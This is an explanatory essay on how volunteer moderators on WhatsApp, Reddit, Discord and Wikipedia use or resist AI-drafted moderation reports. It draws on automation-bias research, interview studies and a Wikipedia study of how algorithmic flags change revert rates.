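# Human control of AI-drafted moderation reports: volunteer administrators and automation bias

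## Volunteer moderation and the points at which AI can enter it

In volunteer moderation, unpaid members of an online community make and enforce its rules. Reddit, Discord and Wikipedia depend on it, as do WhatsApp group chats, though less formally. These volunteers are usually called "administrators" on WhatsApp and Wikipedia and "moderators" on Reddit and Discord. Software can now flag a message that may break the rules, write a short account of it, suggest a response and, where the volunteers allow it, carry out that response.

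Facebook and TikTok instead rely on large-scale automated flagging and on contracted professionals, who apply one standard across the whole platform. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025), a survey of 110 Reddit moderators, contrasts this with "community-reliant" moderation, in which each community interprets its own rules. Unlike contractors, who are paid to judge strangers under rules that somebody else wrote, volunteers work in their spare time, judge people they may meet again, and often apply rules they wrote themselves. Some of those rules, such as a ban on hate speech, hold almost everywhere, while others make sense only locally, such as the ban on Wikipedia links in certain subreddits (Reddit's topic forums).

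Volunteer administrators' powers vary a good deal. Those on WhatsApp, often the people who created the group, have few. Messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the devices of people in the chat can decrypt them, and the company has little sight of what circulates. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (Nayak, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason why moderation there falls to administrators. WhatsApp says a group can hold up to 1,000 people. Administrators can delete other members' messages, according to Which?'s consumer guide *WhatsApp tips and tricks*. They can also decide who may join, using a control that WhatsApp added as groups grew, and restrict posting to administrators, a setting that WhatsApp's *New group setting for admins* (2018) presented as a help to schools, community centres and non-profit organisations. In the test version described in MacRumors' *WhatsApp Group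 Admins Can Delete Any Message for Everyone in Latest Beta* (2022), the chat showed members which administrator had deleted a message.

Reddit's moderation queue collects posts and comments that users have reported, that the moderators' own automated rules have caught, or that the platform's spam detection has flagged. From the queue, a moderator can approve or remove an item, mark it as spam or lock the comments beneath it. Newer versions of the site also let her open a panel on the author and issue a ban. On Discord, the owner of a server (a community with its own text and voice channels) assigns roles that let members delete messages and suspend or ban people, and many servers add bots to help. On Wikipedia, any editor can undo another's change. Administrators, whom the other editors choose, can also delete or protect pages and block accounts.

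### One message, from detection to appeal

Suppose a neighbourhood group on WhatsApp has 400 members and a rule against party politics. On the third day of a water cut, a member writes: "Still no water. The councillor must be filling his swimming pool. Vote for him twice next time!" The call to vote for the councillor is plainly sarcastic, but two sensible administrators could disagree about whether the message is party politics or a complaint about the water supply.

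Someone or something first has to notice the joke. A person may see it while reading the chat, a member may complain, or a keyword tool may match it against a list. The best-known such tool is Reddit's Automoderator, which follows rules that moderators write in advance. If a post matches a pattern, such as a phrase or a website address, the tool flags it, removes it or holds it out of view in the moderation queue. The lists need constant upkeep. Nayak and colleagues cite research in which Reddit moderators required captions on images so that the tool would have text to match. A rule that looked for "vote for" would catch the joke, but it would also catch a harmless request to vote for the colour of the playground fence and miss a campaign message that avoided the phrase.

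A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, can take the rule as an instruction in ordinary words and compare the whole message with it. It can also consider the preceding conversation, if it has access. It can therefore distinguish the playground fence from the election without a new pattern for each. The model may still mistake the sarcasm for an endorsement and, unlike a keyword tool, it can write a fluent explanation for that mistaken reading.

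That explanation comes in the next step, the summary. In an AI-drafted report, an AI summarises suspected violations and may also name a rule and suggest a response. Its report on the joke might read, "A member posted campaign content in support of a local councillor." An administrator who has not seen the message would find nothing odd in that sentence. A person who wrote the summary herself would have had to read the original and would probably have mentioned the water.

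WhatsApp has no tool that scans groups in this way, which Nayak and colleagues attribute to encryption, so they showed administrators mock-ups. In these, an assistant asks the administrator for access to the group's messages, writes a brief report on content that may be inappropriate, and proposes rules that she can accept, edit or delete. Later it notifies her of a violation and asks how she wants to respond. The options include public and private responses because earlier research found that administrators choose between them based on their relationship with the offender. For the joke, an AI could suggest deletion, a private word, a reminder to the whole group or, if its designers included the option, doing nothing.

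The administrator then decides what to do about the message. She may know that the writer makes this kind of joke every week, or that the group has only just recovered from a quarrel over the last election, little of which is in the message itself. She can use this knowledge only if she stops to think about the case, and leaving the decision to her does not guarantee that she will. Where volunteers have allowed it, an AI could decide instead by applying the rule and any exceptions they wrote down.

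Deleting a message takes a moment. Software can do it at any hour, while a person has to be awake and near a phone. Speed matters more for a threat or somebody's home address than for a joke about a swimming pool.

Finally, the writer may object to the decision. A Reddit user can write to the moderators through the site's message system. On WhatsApp, an appeal is likely to be a private message to the administrator or an argument in the group, in front of 400 neighbours. An AI could assemble the original message, the rule and similar past cases, and draft a reply. A human moderator can reconsider, apologise and restore some goodwill. However, appeals correct only some errors, because the author of an abusive message that nobody noticed has no reason to complain.

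### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-point scale of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts entirely alone. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, builds on the scale by separating four functions that a machine might take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each function can have its own level of automation, so a group could automate detection almost completely and leave deletion entirely to people.

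Applied to the decision about the joke, the scale looks like this:

| Level | Division of labour | The joke about the councillor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help | The administrator reads the chat and decides |
| 2–3 | The computer lists the options, or a short selection of them | "Delete, warn privately, remind the group, ignore" |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | "Suggested response: delete" |
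| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | One tap on "approve" deletes the joke |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person objects in time | The joke disappears in an hour unless she stops it |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person | She receives a notice of the deletion |
| 8–9 | The computer acts and informs her only if she asks, or if it selects the case for notice | She may find the deletion in a log |
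| 10 | The computer acts alone and takes no account of the person | She has no part in the case |

In a propose-only design, which stays at level 5 or below, AI may flag, summarise and suggest, but only a person can remove, warn or ban. Delegated action begins at level 6, where AI removes, holds or warns on its own under rules the moderators have set. Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the administrator doesn't respond. If the administrator is at work all day and never opens the notification, the joke stays up at level 5 but is removed at level 6.

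Automoderator, which long predates current language models, can fall on either side of that border. A rule that only flags a post leaves the decision to the moderator. A rule that removes a post or holds it for review is delegated action, because the post is hidden before anyone has looked at it. The scale describes an administrator's formal authority rather than how much attention they pay. If an administrator approves every suggestion without reading it, a system that is formally level 5 operates at something close to level 7.

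### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to rely on its lack of output, despite other available evidence. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in simulated flights and described the bias as a shortcut in which people use the automated cue in place of watching and checking. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because the system did not point it out. The administrator commits an error of commission if she deletes the joke because the report labelled it campaigning, even though three days of complaints about water appear directly above it. She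 commits an error of omission if she stops reading the chat because the AI now does so, and leaves up an insult in local slang that the AI did not flag.

Skitka's first experiment measured both. Eighty students flew a simple simulator that presented 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had only the instruments, and the other half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could fail but that the instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

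Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (about 3 per cent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the correct reading was on their screen. On average, they estimated that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94, so blind faith does not explain their errors very well.

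Students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The equivalent for a moderation team would be a tool that helps it catch more violations overall, even though moderators miss some they would have caught without it.

Experience did not protect pilots from automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made as many of these errors as people working alone. Neither an order to verify every instruction nor the word "Verify" on the screen made a difference. Only explaining the two kinds of error during training helped. It reduced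 errors of commission from 3.84 out of six to 2.59 but had no effect on errors of omission.

These results apply only partly to moderation. The students knew that their instruments were infallible, and each event had one correct response. An administrator who doubts a report can check it against the conversation, her memory of the member and her sense of what the rule is for, but none of these clearly signals an error. The cockpit studies cannot show whether this would make her slower to overrule the machine or, since she knows her neighbours better than the students knew their gauges, quicker.

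People can also rely on automation too little. In their 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect "disuse". Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. For a moderator, disuse could mean dismissing every flag unread, including any about a real threat.

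### Precision, recall and the threshold

Disuse often begins with false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who set an alarm without considering how rare the target event is.

Suppose the neighbourhood group produces 1,000 messages a week, 20 of which break a rule. A system gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and flags every message that scores above a set threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, it flags 15 messages, 12 of which break a rule. Precision is the share of flagged messages that break a rule, which here is 12 out of 15, or 80 per cent. Recall is the share of rule-breaking messages that the system flags. Here it flags 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent, and misses the other eight.

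The administrator thinks eight missed violations are too many and lowers the threshold to 0.5. The system now flags 60 messages, of which 18 break a rule. Recall rises to 90 per cent and precision falls to 30 per cent. The new flags include the joke, which scored 0.6. The system has wrongly flagged only 42 of the 980 harmless messages, about 4 per cent, but because harmless messages outnumber the others by 49 to 1, seven flags in ten are mistaken.

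A better system could improve both figures, but with a given system, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If the system only proposes actions, an unpaid administrator has to read the 42 messages it flagged by mistake, whereas a system that deletes whatever it flags would remove those neighbours' messages from the chat. Volunteers who let the system delete messages therefore have reason to set a higher threshold for deletion than for flagging.

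## What administrators want AI to do, and their reasons

WhatsApp does not yet offer administrators an AI that proposes moderation actions or one that takes them. To find out what administrators would want, Nayak and colleagues interviewed 20 of them in India and showed them what such an assistant might look like. Many welcomed help with spotting problems and writing rules, at least in large groups. They were much more reluctant to let software deal with the member who had caused the problem.

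### Two phases and six screens

The researchers recruited people who ran at least one group and had already had trouble in it, finding them through social media and among their own acquaintances. They interviewed each person for about an hour over Zoom, in Hindi or English. They also sorted the groups by how formally members dealt with one another, and the answers differed a good deal between more and less formal groups.

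Four participants ran formal groups, all at universities, where administrators tend to write the rules down, pin them and repost them. Five ran semi-formal groups, whose members were neighbours, former colleagues, computer science students, people with albinism, or shoppers who bought beauty products together. One housing-society group in Chennai had 400 members and banned political posts, much like the group in the councillor example. The other eleven groups consisted mainly of friends or family and rarely had written rules. When a relative posted misinformation in one of them, the administrator explained the problem privately and asked the relative to delete the post. These counts are approximate because one woman's group appears as a friends' group in the paper's table but as a university group in its text.

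In the first phase, the administrators asked Meta AI, the chatbot built into WhatsApp, to draft rules for their groups, and thought aloud as they revised the results. Most wrote prompts with little detail, such as "some rules for friends' group", and got back 12 to 15 rules in formal language. Even so, the drafts sometimes included useful ideas that the administrators had not considered. The administrator of the albinism group, whose members often send voice messages, liked a rule about keeping recordings short and clear. Another administrator estimated that the chatbot had saved her an hour or two.

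The drafts needed work. A university administrator found his "very lenient" and asked for stricter rules with consequences. The neighbourhood administrator changed a blanket ban on advertising so that residents could promote their own businesses. Two people's drafts lacked rules their groups already had. One had forgotten her instructions for placing orders, and the other had forgotten a ban on sexual content that he introduced after an incident. These look like errors of omission, in which a long, tidy list made the gaps easy to overlook. However, nobody compared these drafts with rules that administrators wrote alone, so the two might have forgotten the same rules without a chatbot.

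The second phase used six mock-up screens, and no one shared real messages. Four screens showed, in order, the request for access, the report, the suggested rules and the response to a violation. The report only counted potentially inappropriate messages by category. Of the other two screens, one showed a weekly summary with the number of flagged messages and the trend since a rule was introduced, and the other proposed new rules as the conversation changed.

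### Reasons for keeping the decision

Administrators repeatedly said they wanted an assistant that understood context well enough to tell sarcasm from hostility and a political joke from propaganda. They doubted that one could, especially in a language other than English. The woman who ran the beauty-products group said that her members joke a lot, don't always write in English and refer to films and memes, any of which an AI might flag as spam or abuse. Many Indian groups also mix languages, which Nayak and colleagues say current language technology often handles badly because its designers built it mainly for English. Some administrators thought the report could mislead even if every flag in it was right, because it gave the number of problematic messages without the dates. A burst in one day is more urgent than the same number over several days.

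The study did not test these predictions about AI. Participants had used Meta AI only in English and never on their own chats. A more capable model could also weaken this objection, but would be less likely to weaken one about friendship or consent. The objection applies even when an administrator keeps the final say. If an assistant flags banter as harassment, she still has to read the flag and correct it, and Nayak and colleagues point out that constant correction would add to her work.

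Personal ties gave some administrators a different reason to limit the AI's role. The man who ran a small friends' group said that if an AI messaged a friend on his behalf, it would feel like "AI censorship". He and others in close-knit groups wanted to handle violations themselves, particularly minor or first offences, although they were happy for an AI to help with the wording if they could edit the message before it was sent. They also wanted to write to repeat offenders personally, as a deliberate last step before removing them. Another man deleted a rule about permanent bans from his draft because the members were all good friends, and he expected them to mock him for posting rules at all. Even an AI that identified the right message and cited the right rule could offend a friend, because the reminder would come from the AI rather than the administrator.

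In formal groups, some administrators worried that an AI's warning would lack authority because it would sound neutral, and thought members would take a message from a person more seriously. Some also wanted to hear from the offender before deciding what to do, but an automatic warning would go out first. Nayak and colleagues interpret this with the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's idea of "boundary work", the effort experts make to separate their field from others and so protect their standing in it. On that reading, administrators who insist on human involvement protect the group from clumsy enforcement and also keep themselves indispensable. The second motive is plausible, but none of the administrators quoted in the paper describes it, and interviews are a poor way to tell the two motives apart.

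Administrators of large, formal groups were fairly open to letting an AI read the chat, since their members mostly discuss assignments and timetables. But many felt they had no right to decide this alone. They wanted members to give explicit consent and to be able to withdraw it, and some would have suspended the AI's access during an election or an emotional discussion. Across the groups, almost everyone refused to share messages about political views or health, or private details such as home addresses. They were much less worried about sharing links to news stories and videos, or the group's name, size and description. The neighbourhood administrator said he would be less concerned if all the processing took place on his phone.

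Consent, though, concerns whether an assistant may read messages and doesn't settle who should make moderation decisions. An assistant that only drafts reports needs to see the same messages as one that deletes them, so a group could reasonably refuse both or agree to both. Restricting what the assistant can read also conflicts with the demand for context. An assistant with access only to the group's description and links would not see the three days of complaints about water that make the joke about the councillor understandable. If members withheld political messages, it would not see the joke either.

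Finally, administrators who shared a group with others wanted those others to agree. The woman who ran a large friends' group said that she would seek a consensus before adopting a rule that an AI had proposed. Others would have discussed it with their co-administrators or posted it in the group for comment. Nayak and colleagues explain that such a rule comes neither from the administrator's own judgement nor from a discussion or a member's request, so it needs support from somewhere else. This reason applies mainly to rules and less easily to individual messages, because a team that debated every deletion would leave abuse up in the meantime. The researchers interviewed only one administrator from each group, and several said they would be uncomfortable discussing the group in front of the others, so the study provides little evidence of how such teams settle disagreements about an AI's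 advice.

### What they would hand over

Nayak and colleagues conclude that administrators divided the work into informational tasks, such as summarising violations and spotting trends, and relational ones, such as confronting a member. They were willing to hand over the first kind. The size and closeness of the group mattered as well:

| Task | Large or more formal groups | Small, close-knit groups |
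|---|---|---|
| Draft rules | A useful start, often made stricter | Often out of place; if used, short and friendly |
| Report problematic content | Useful for messages that administrators would miss | Unnecessary, and close to micromanagement |
| Summarise the week | Of interest, but few planned to use it actively | Little value |
| Suggest new rules | Welcome, subject to discussion | Redundant |
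| Warn a member privately | Welcome to some, especially with strangers; others feared a loss of authority | Mostly a job for the administrator, with help on the wording |
| Warn the whole group | Welcome to some | Unnecessary or embarrassing |

Much of what administrators liked about the reports was that they showed patterns across many messages. The woman who ran the group of former colleagues said that if a report showed frequent political arguments, she would introduce a rule against them or remind people of the existing one. A university administrator thought that a run of messages that annoyed people without breaking a rule might call for a separate group. Another saw the reports as a check on himself, since they might show that a rule was too strict for the way his friends talked. A few wrong flags do limited harm when reports are used this way, because a slightly inaccurate count can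 still show an administrator that her group argues about politics. But a single wrong flag can lead to a member getting a warning he did not deserve.

The weekly summary drew strong interest from people who felt overwhelmed by the volume of messages in their groups, yet few of them planned to use it actively. Administrators who step in only when a serious problem arises or a member complains had even less use for it. One university administrator said it mattered whether "the chat feels clean", regardless of the statistics. This is a problem for a propose-only design because, even if the AI finds every violation that week, nothing changes in the group unless someone opens the report.

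The division between information and relationships is also not clear-cut. Flagging is classed as informational, but deciding whether a remark is an insult or an old joke between friends requires knowing the friends. Administrators were willing to delegate flagging but doubted that an AI could do it well in their own groups.

### When they wanted AI to step in

Some administrators wanted the AI to message offenders for them. One woman ran a large group of computer science students, mostly men, some of whom occasionally broke the rules by posting adult humour. She would have used an AI to warn the ones she didn't know, because "if I message them myself, they might harass me." Other administrators of large or public groups also liked the idea of using AI as a buffer between themselves and strangers, particularly where gender or social hierarchy made confrontation risky.

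Her case is a serious problem for the view that a human touch always improves enforcement, because the person who supplies it also receives the reply. A design that requires an administrator to send every warning under her own name is a small burden in a group of friends, but may be a heavy one for a woman in her position. She might reasonably prefer a stiff, impersonal message.

Some administrators in large, formal groups wanted the AI to post warnings to everyone. They thought a general reminder would avoid singling anybody out, show that someone was watching, and save them from writing to each offender when several people had done the same thing. One administrator said the same message would seem passive-aggressive or controlling in a small group.

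A few administrators of small groups preferred the AI to play the "bad cop" because they knew the offender. They found it awkward to correct a close friend, and an elderly relative might find a younger relative's correction disrespectful. They saw the AI's impersonality as a way to protect these relationships, whereas another administrator feared it would hurt a friendship. According to Nayak and colleagues, some also hoped an AI would make conflicts with co-administrators less personal.

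The administrators who liked automatic warnings may still have wanted to decide when to send them. On the mock-up screen, the assistant reported a violation and waited for the administrator to choose a response. If she chose a private warning from the AI, she would have made the decision herself and left only the delivery to the AI, which is level 5 on the scale of automation. The researchers' coding notes describe AI as acceptable mainly as a drafting aid or as a buffer with oversight. The paper does not establish how many of the administrators who liked automatic warnings would also have let the assistant decide when to send them.

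No one tested whether AI would act as a buffer between administrators and members, either. Members can see who a group's administrators are, so a member who resents a warning from an AI may well blame the administrator who turned it on. If the AI has misread a joke, that administrator will probably have to apologise for it too.

### Moderators who already use automation

Reddit's moderators have let Automoderator act on their behalf for years. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) moderated on the site for over a year and interviewed 16 other moderators about the tool. The interviewees came from some of Reddit's most popular communities, according to MIT Technology Review (2019). Wen, Crowe and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in a later review of such research, *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics*.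 Automoderator took over menial tasks and spared moderators some of the emotional strain, but they had to keep its rules up to date and check for wrong decisions, because it missed context and struggled with cultural and linguistic nuance. They also could not always work out why it had acted.

WhatsApp administrators expect the same problems with context that the Reddit moderators had already encountered with their keyword-based tool. The Reddit moderators still relied heavily on that tool, so errors of context did not stop them from delegating routine work, even to a system that captures much less of a sentence's meaning than a language model does.

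Moderators have made the same complaint about newer tools. For *Needling Through the Threads*, Liu, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) built Needle, which charts activity, votes and "toxicity" across a subreddit and highlights comments with high toxicity scores. The scores come from Perspective, a general-purpose classifier that rates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Ten moderators, averaging more than six years' experience, tried Needle on recent data from their own subreddits. Six said that this kind of detection makes mistakes with their communities' language. A moderator from a gaming subreddit explained that phrases which look toxic can be praise there, and another had seen ordinary emotional talk about sport misclassified.

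Eight of the ten nevertheless found the highlighting useful. One described the score as a "second opinion" for cases where they were unsure whether to remove a comment. Three said that humans made all their decisions, so that they could take account of the community's norms and stay consistent with past rulings. Needle itself takes no action, but one moderator proposed using its chart to update Automoderator. If the chart showed a sudden spike, the team would find out what people were arguing about and add the relevant words to the filter. Moderators can evidently want human judgement for doubtful comments and still use a keyword filter for a whole topic.

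In *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022), Schluger, Chang and colleagues gave nine Wikipedia administrators a tool for monitoring talk pages, where editors discuss articles. After each comment, a model estimates the probability that the next one will be antisocial. The tool ranks live conversations by this risk and uses arrows to show whether it is rising. The model's reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 69.8 per cent, close to that of some tools Wikipedia already used.

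One administrator knew of about 60 conversations that were always at risk, far too many to watch. Five of the nine administrators thought that both the score and its recent changes would help them find conversations that needed attention. One said they would trust a browser plug-in that pointed out a heated discussion, but would be less inclined to trust one that recommended blocking someone. The two plug-ins are several levels apart on Sheridan's scale, and this administrator's trust was lower for the second even though both are well below the level at which software acts by itself.

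Part of the reason is that the rudest comment often isn't the start of the problem. Wikipedia's administrators call it "civil POV pushing" (for "point of view") when editors never swear or break a rule but press their opinion until somebody loses his temper. An administrator who sees only the outburst may punish the wrong person, or punish the right one too harshly. Several of the nine administrators went further and asked for a tool that would pick out the comment likely to set off a quarrel, which would bring it close to assigning blame. Five also wanted to see data about the people involved, such as their usernames, time on the site or past actions. The researchers treated both requests as ethically risky. Talk pages are public, so reading them hardly raises a question of consent, but profiling the editors raises a separate privacy problem.

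The broadest of these studies comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that develops moderation tools, and the consultancy ReD Associates. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026, *Collective Intelligence Online*) spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 ordinary members from 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky. They also watched moderators confer in private channels, which gives their evidence an advantage over interviews about hypothetical software. They concluded that moderators were asking for help understanding content faster, not for tools that removed it automatically. Moderators wanted to see a member's history, the earlier part of the thread and past decisions in similar cases in one place.

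Moderators' decisions can depend heavily on information outside the message. In one example, a member of a subreddit about gender and identity posted a long personal story containing the phrase "I'm a real woman", which could have been a statement of her own identity or a dig at transgender women. The moderator looked at her profile, found that she was active in anti-trans communities, and removed both the comment and the user. In another example, a moderator deleted the phrase "snitches get stitches" from a heated thread. The moderator didn't believe the author meant any violence, but knew from experience that the phrase tended to make arguments worse. A language model could in principle use information from a member's profile if someone supplied it, but the knowledge of how a phrase affects arguments exists largely in the moderator's memory.

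Written rules would be an incomplete guide for such a model, because moderators in all 13 communities relaxed them in certain places or at certain times. One subreddit banned self-promotion but allowed it on Fridays. A Discord server about UFOs had a channel where members could insult one another for hours, though racist slurs and bullying were still banned. A system that applied only the published rules would remove the insults from that channel, even though the moderators had set it up to keep quarrels away from everyone else.

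Abonizio and colleagues also distinguish "shielding", or removing harmful content and people, from "shepherding", the slower work of explaining the rules and persuading well-meaning members to follow them. Moderators valued shepherding as the most human and often the most rewarding part of the role. They did not want to automate it, but they asked for editable explanations and summaries of a member's history to make it easier. This distinction resembles the one the WhatsApp administrators made between relational and informational work. Personal intervention can also fail. One Wikipedia administrator had stopped posting public appeals for calm because people in an argument assume that a punishment is coming when an uninvolved administrator appears.

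Moderators in the Jigsaw study also made exceptions. They were most interested in new tools for training new colleagues, for surges such as an election season, and for emergencies. At a workshop, a moderator from an area prone to natural disasters suggested that AI could take over when a blackout cut off the whole team, and said it "would be fine" if it removed too much during a hurricane. This moderator was willing to delegate action fully to AI and accept its errors in advance, because otherwise there would be no moderation.

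In all five studies, volunteers accept software that directs their attention but complain that it misses context. They resist most when software judges a person. Because WhatsApp groups are private, administrators there also raise the objection about consent, and the one about friendship is stronger. Trying a working tool may also reduce resistance. Abonizio and colleagues report that moderators became less sceptical after they had tried a prototype and adapted it to their own rules, although Jigsaw had built the prototype and had an interest in the result. Jigsaw later gave the finished version to professional safety teams instead of volunteers, partly because the early tests had raised concerns about misuse.

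### Stated preferences and actual reliance

None of these studies can show what share of volunteers would choose a propose-only design. The samples are small and include only people who agreed to talk. In the WhatsApp study, they were mostly urban, between 20 and 40, and at or past college. Nayak and colleagues note that rural users, people who do not speak English and people with lower literacy might have different views. These users might benefit more from an assistant that writes rules and warnings for them, or find its mistakes harder to notice. The participants ranged from data scientists to people who had barely used AI, yet their main concerns were the same, which is some evidence that the answers do not simply reflect technical knowledge.

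A more serious gap is that nobody measured how far the WhatsApp administrators relied on AI when making decisions. Nayak and colleagues argue that administrators promote accountability and limit over-reliance by keeping authority over enforcement, but this is the researchers' interpretation. The mock-ups contained no wrong suggestions, so the study cannot show whether an administrator who insists on deciding would spot one. Later experiments on moderation test this directly. In the engine-fire simulation, nearly all the pilots acted on a false automatic warning, although they too held sensible views about such warnings.

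In the Needle trial, six of the ten moderators started by sorting the posts by toxicity, highest first. Within a thread, they typically went straight to the comments that the tool had highlighted, or hid everything else. Three said that the highlighting helped them catch comments they might have missed. The moderators removed nothing without reading it and could disagree with any score. But a moderator who filters out low-scoring comments is already relying on the tool's scores, and she will miss any insult that was wrongly scored low.

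## How AI flags change what moderators remove

Flags and highlights like those in the Needle trial could change what a community removes by leading people to content they would otherwise have missed, or by persuading them to remove content they would otherwise have left alone. The best evidence comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers have reviewed millions of edits with machine-generated flags beside them, and a public history records every edit that somebody later undid.

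### From score to flag

The score behind a flag often comes from a classifier, a program trained on examples that people have labelled. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lost in Moderation* how commercial moderation services work. The community's software sends a comment to the service, which returns separate scores for categories such as hate speech. Whoever runs the community chooses the thresholds and what happens to comments that score above them. They can show the score to a moderator, send only borderline cases to a person, or delete everything that scores too high.

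Some systems use two thresholds to sort posts into three groups. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, built one for hate speech that allowed posts scoring below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and left the rest for a person to review. They tested many pairs of thresholds on 738 labelled English posts and chose the pair that required the least human review while allowing no more than 5 per cent of the hateful posts and flagging no more than 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

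When the neighbourhood group lowered its threshold, the joke about the councillor gained a flag although the joke had not changed. If an administrator then deletes it, the flag probably caused the deletion. Researchers can use the same reasoning to measure the effect of flags on Wikipedia.

### Edits on either side of a threshold

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. Editors of these editions could turn on a feature called RCFilters, which put coloured dots beside edits in the list of recent changes. The colour depended on the probability that the edit was damaging, as estimated by a machine-learning system called ORES. A yellow dot meant "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". The yellow threshold was chosen to miss fewer damaging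 edits, and the red threshold to flag fewer good ones by mistake. Flagged edits stayed in the article until somebody reverted (undid) them.

To measure the flag's effect, TeBlunthuis and colleagues looked only at edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold. Flagged edits are worse on average, and people would revert more of them even without the flag, so comparing all flagged edits with all unflagged ones would reveal little about the flag. Suppose the orange dot appears at 0.600. An edit that scores 0.599 is about as likely to be damaging as one that scores 0.601, but only the second gets the dot. Economists use the same method, called regression discontinuity, to compare students who barely passed an exam with students who barely failed.

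Revert rates rise gradually with the score even without a flag. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a separate trend on each side of the threshold and measured the jump between them at the threshold. That jump is the effect of the flag if nothing else changes at that score. Editors had little control over which side of the threshold an edit fell on, and the thresholds varied between editions and over time, so an unrelated change at the same scores is unlikely. The assumption is weakest at the red threshold, because some editions had bots that reverted edits at or above that score.

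The researchers counted a revert only if someone other than the author undid the edit within 48 hours. These are their estimates for English Wikipedia:

| Editors | Threshold | Revert rate just below | Revert rate just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Maybe damaging | 5.6% | 17% |
| All | Likely damaging | 25% | 47% |
| All | Very likely damaging | 73% | 80% |
| Unregistered | Maybe damaging | 13.5% | 19.2% |
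| Registered | Maybe damaging | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Unregistered | Likely damaging | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Registered | Likely damaging | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Registered, no user page | Maybe damaging | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Registered, with user page | Maybe damaging | 4.0% | 7.4% |

The estimates come from separate models, so those for the smaller groups do not average out exactly to those for all editors.

A flag tripled the revert rate at the lowest (yellow) threshold and nearly doubled it at the middle (orange) one. The yellow result is surprising because RCFilters hides yellow dots by default. Editors who had chosen to display them presumably did much of the extra reverting. The effect was smaller at the red threshold, where people already reverted almost three-quarters of edits without a red dot. Those edits also scored high enough for an orange dot, so the comparison there is between red and orange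 flags rather than between a flag and none.

The method measures the effect only near the thresholds. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also tried to compare Wikipedia before and after ORES arrived, but revert rates varied too much over time to isolate a change. So the flags may have increased total reverts, or they may only have led reviewers to spend more time on flagged edits and less on the rest.

### Registered and unregistered editors

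When people edited Wikipedia without an account, the list of changes showed their internet address instead of a username. Reviewers have long treated such edits with suspicion. A handbook for Wikipedia editors advises people looking for vandalism to "consider the source". The philosopher Paul de Laat has argued that this leads to unfair scrutiny of unregistered editors while others get away with similar behaviour.

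The flags narrowed the gap between how often reviewers reverted unregistered and registered editors. Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, reviewers reverted unregistered editors' edits about twice as often as registered editors' edits. Just above it, they reverted 50 per cent of unregistered editors' edits and 45 per cent of registered editors' edits. ORES overestimated the risk of unregistered editors' edits, so at the same score those edits should have been slightly better on average, which makes the original gap harder to justify. The gap narrowed because reverts of registered editors' edits rose more steeply, not because reverts of unregistered editors' edits fell.

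At the "very likely damaging" threshold, the flag raised the odds of a revert more for unregistered editors (by a factor of 1.43 to 1.62) than for registered editors (1.11 to 1.49). Far fewer edits score this high, and the bots make the result less reliable, so TeBlunthuis and colleagues give more weight to the lower thresholds.

A second comparison complicates the case for flags as a remedy for bias. Most committed editors create a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile, and the names of editors without one appear in red. Among registered editors, a "maybe damaging" flag widened the gap between these groups, raising the revert rate by 12.5 percentage points for those without a user page and by only 3.4 points for those with one. The researchers found no clear difference between the two groups at the higher thresholds.

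One explanation is that a missing user page attracts little suspicion by itself, so there was no unfair scrutiny for the flag to correct. That does not explain why the flag affected newcomers more. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that flags may replace some of the signals reviewers rely on and reinforce others. Reviewers who see an orange dot may stop caring whether the editor has an account, but they may treat a yellow dot and a red name as confirming each other.

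Many of the edits flagged as "maybe damaging" came from well-meaning newcomers, and earlier research on Wikipedia found that newcomers whose edits get reverted are less likely to continue. A small administrator team could lose new members in the same way if its tool flags their unfamiliar phrasing.

### Attention or deference

The jumps in revert rates have two possible explanations. Flags may draw reviewers' attention to damaging edits, which they then judge on their merits. Or reviewers may defer to the flags and revert edits they would otherwise have accepted, which would be an error of commission whenever the edit was sound.

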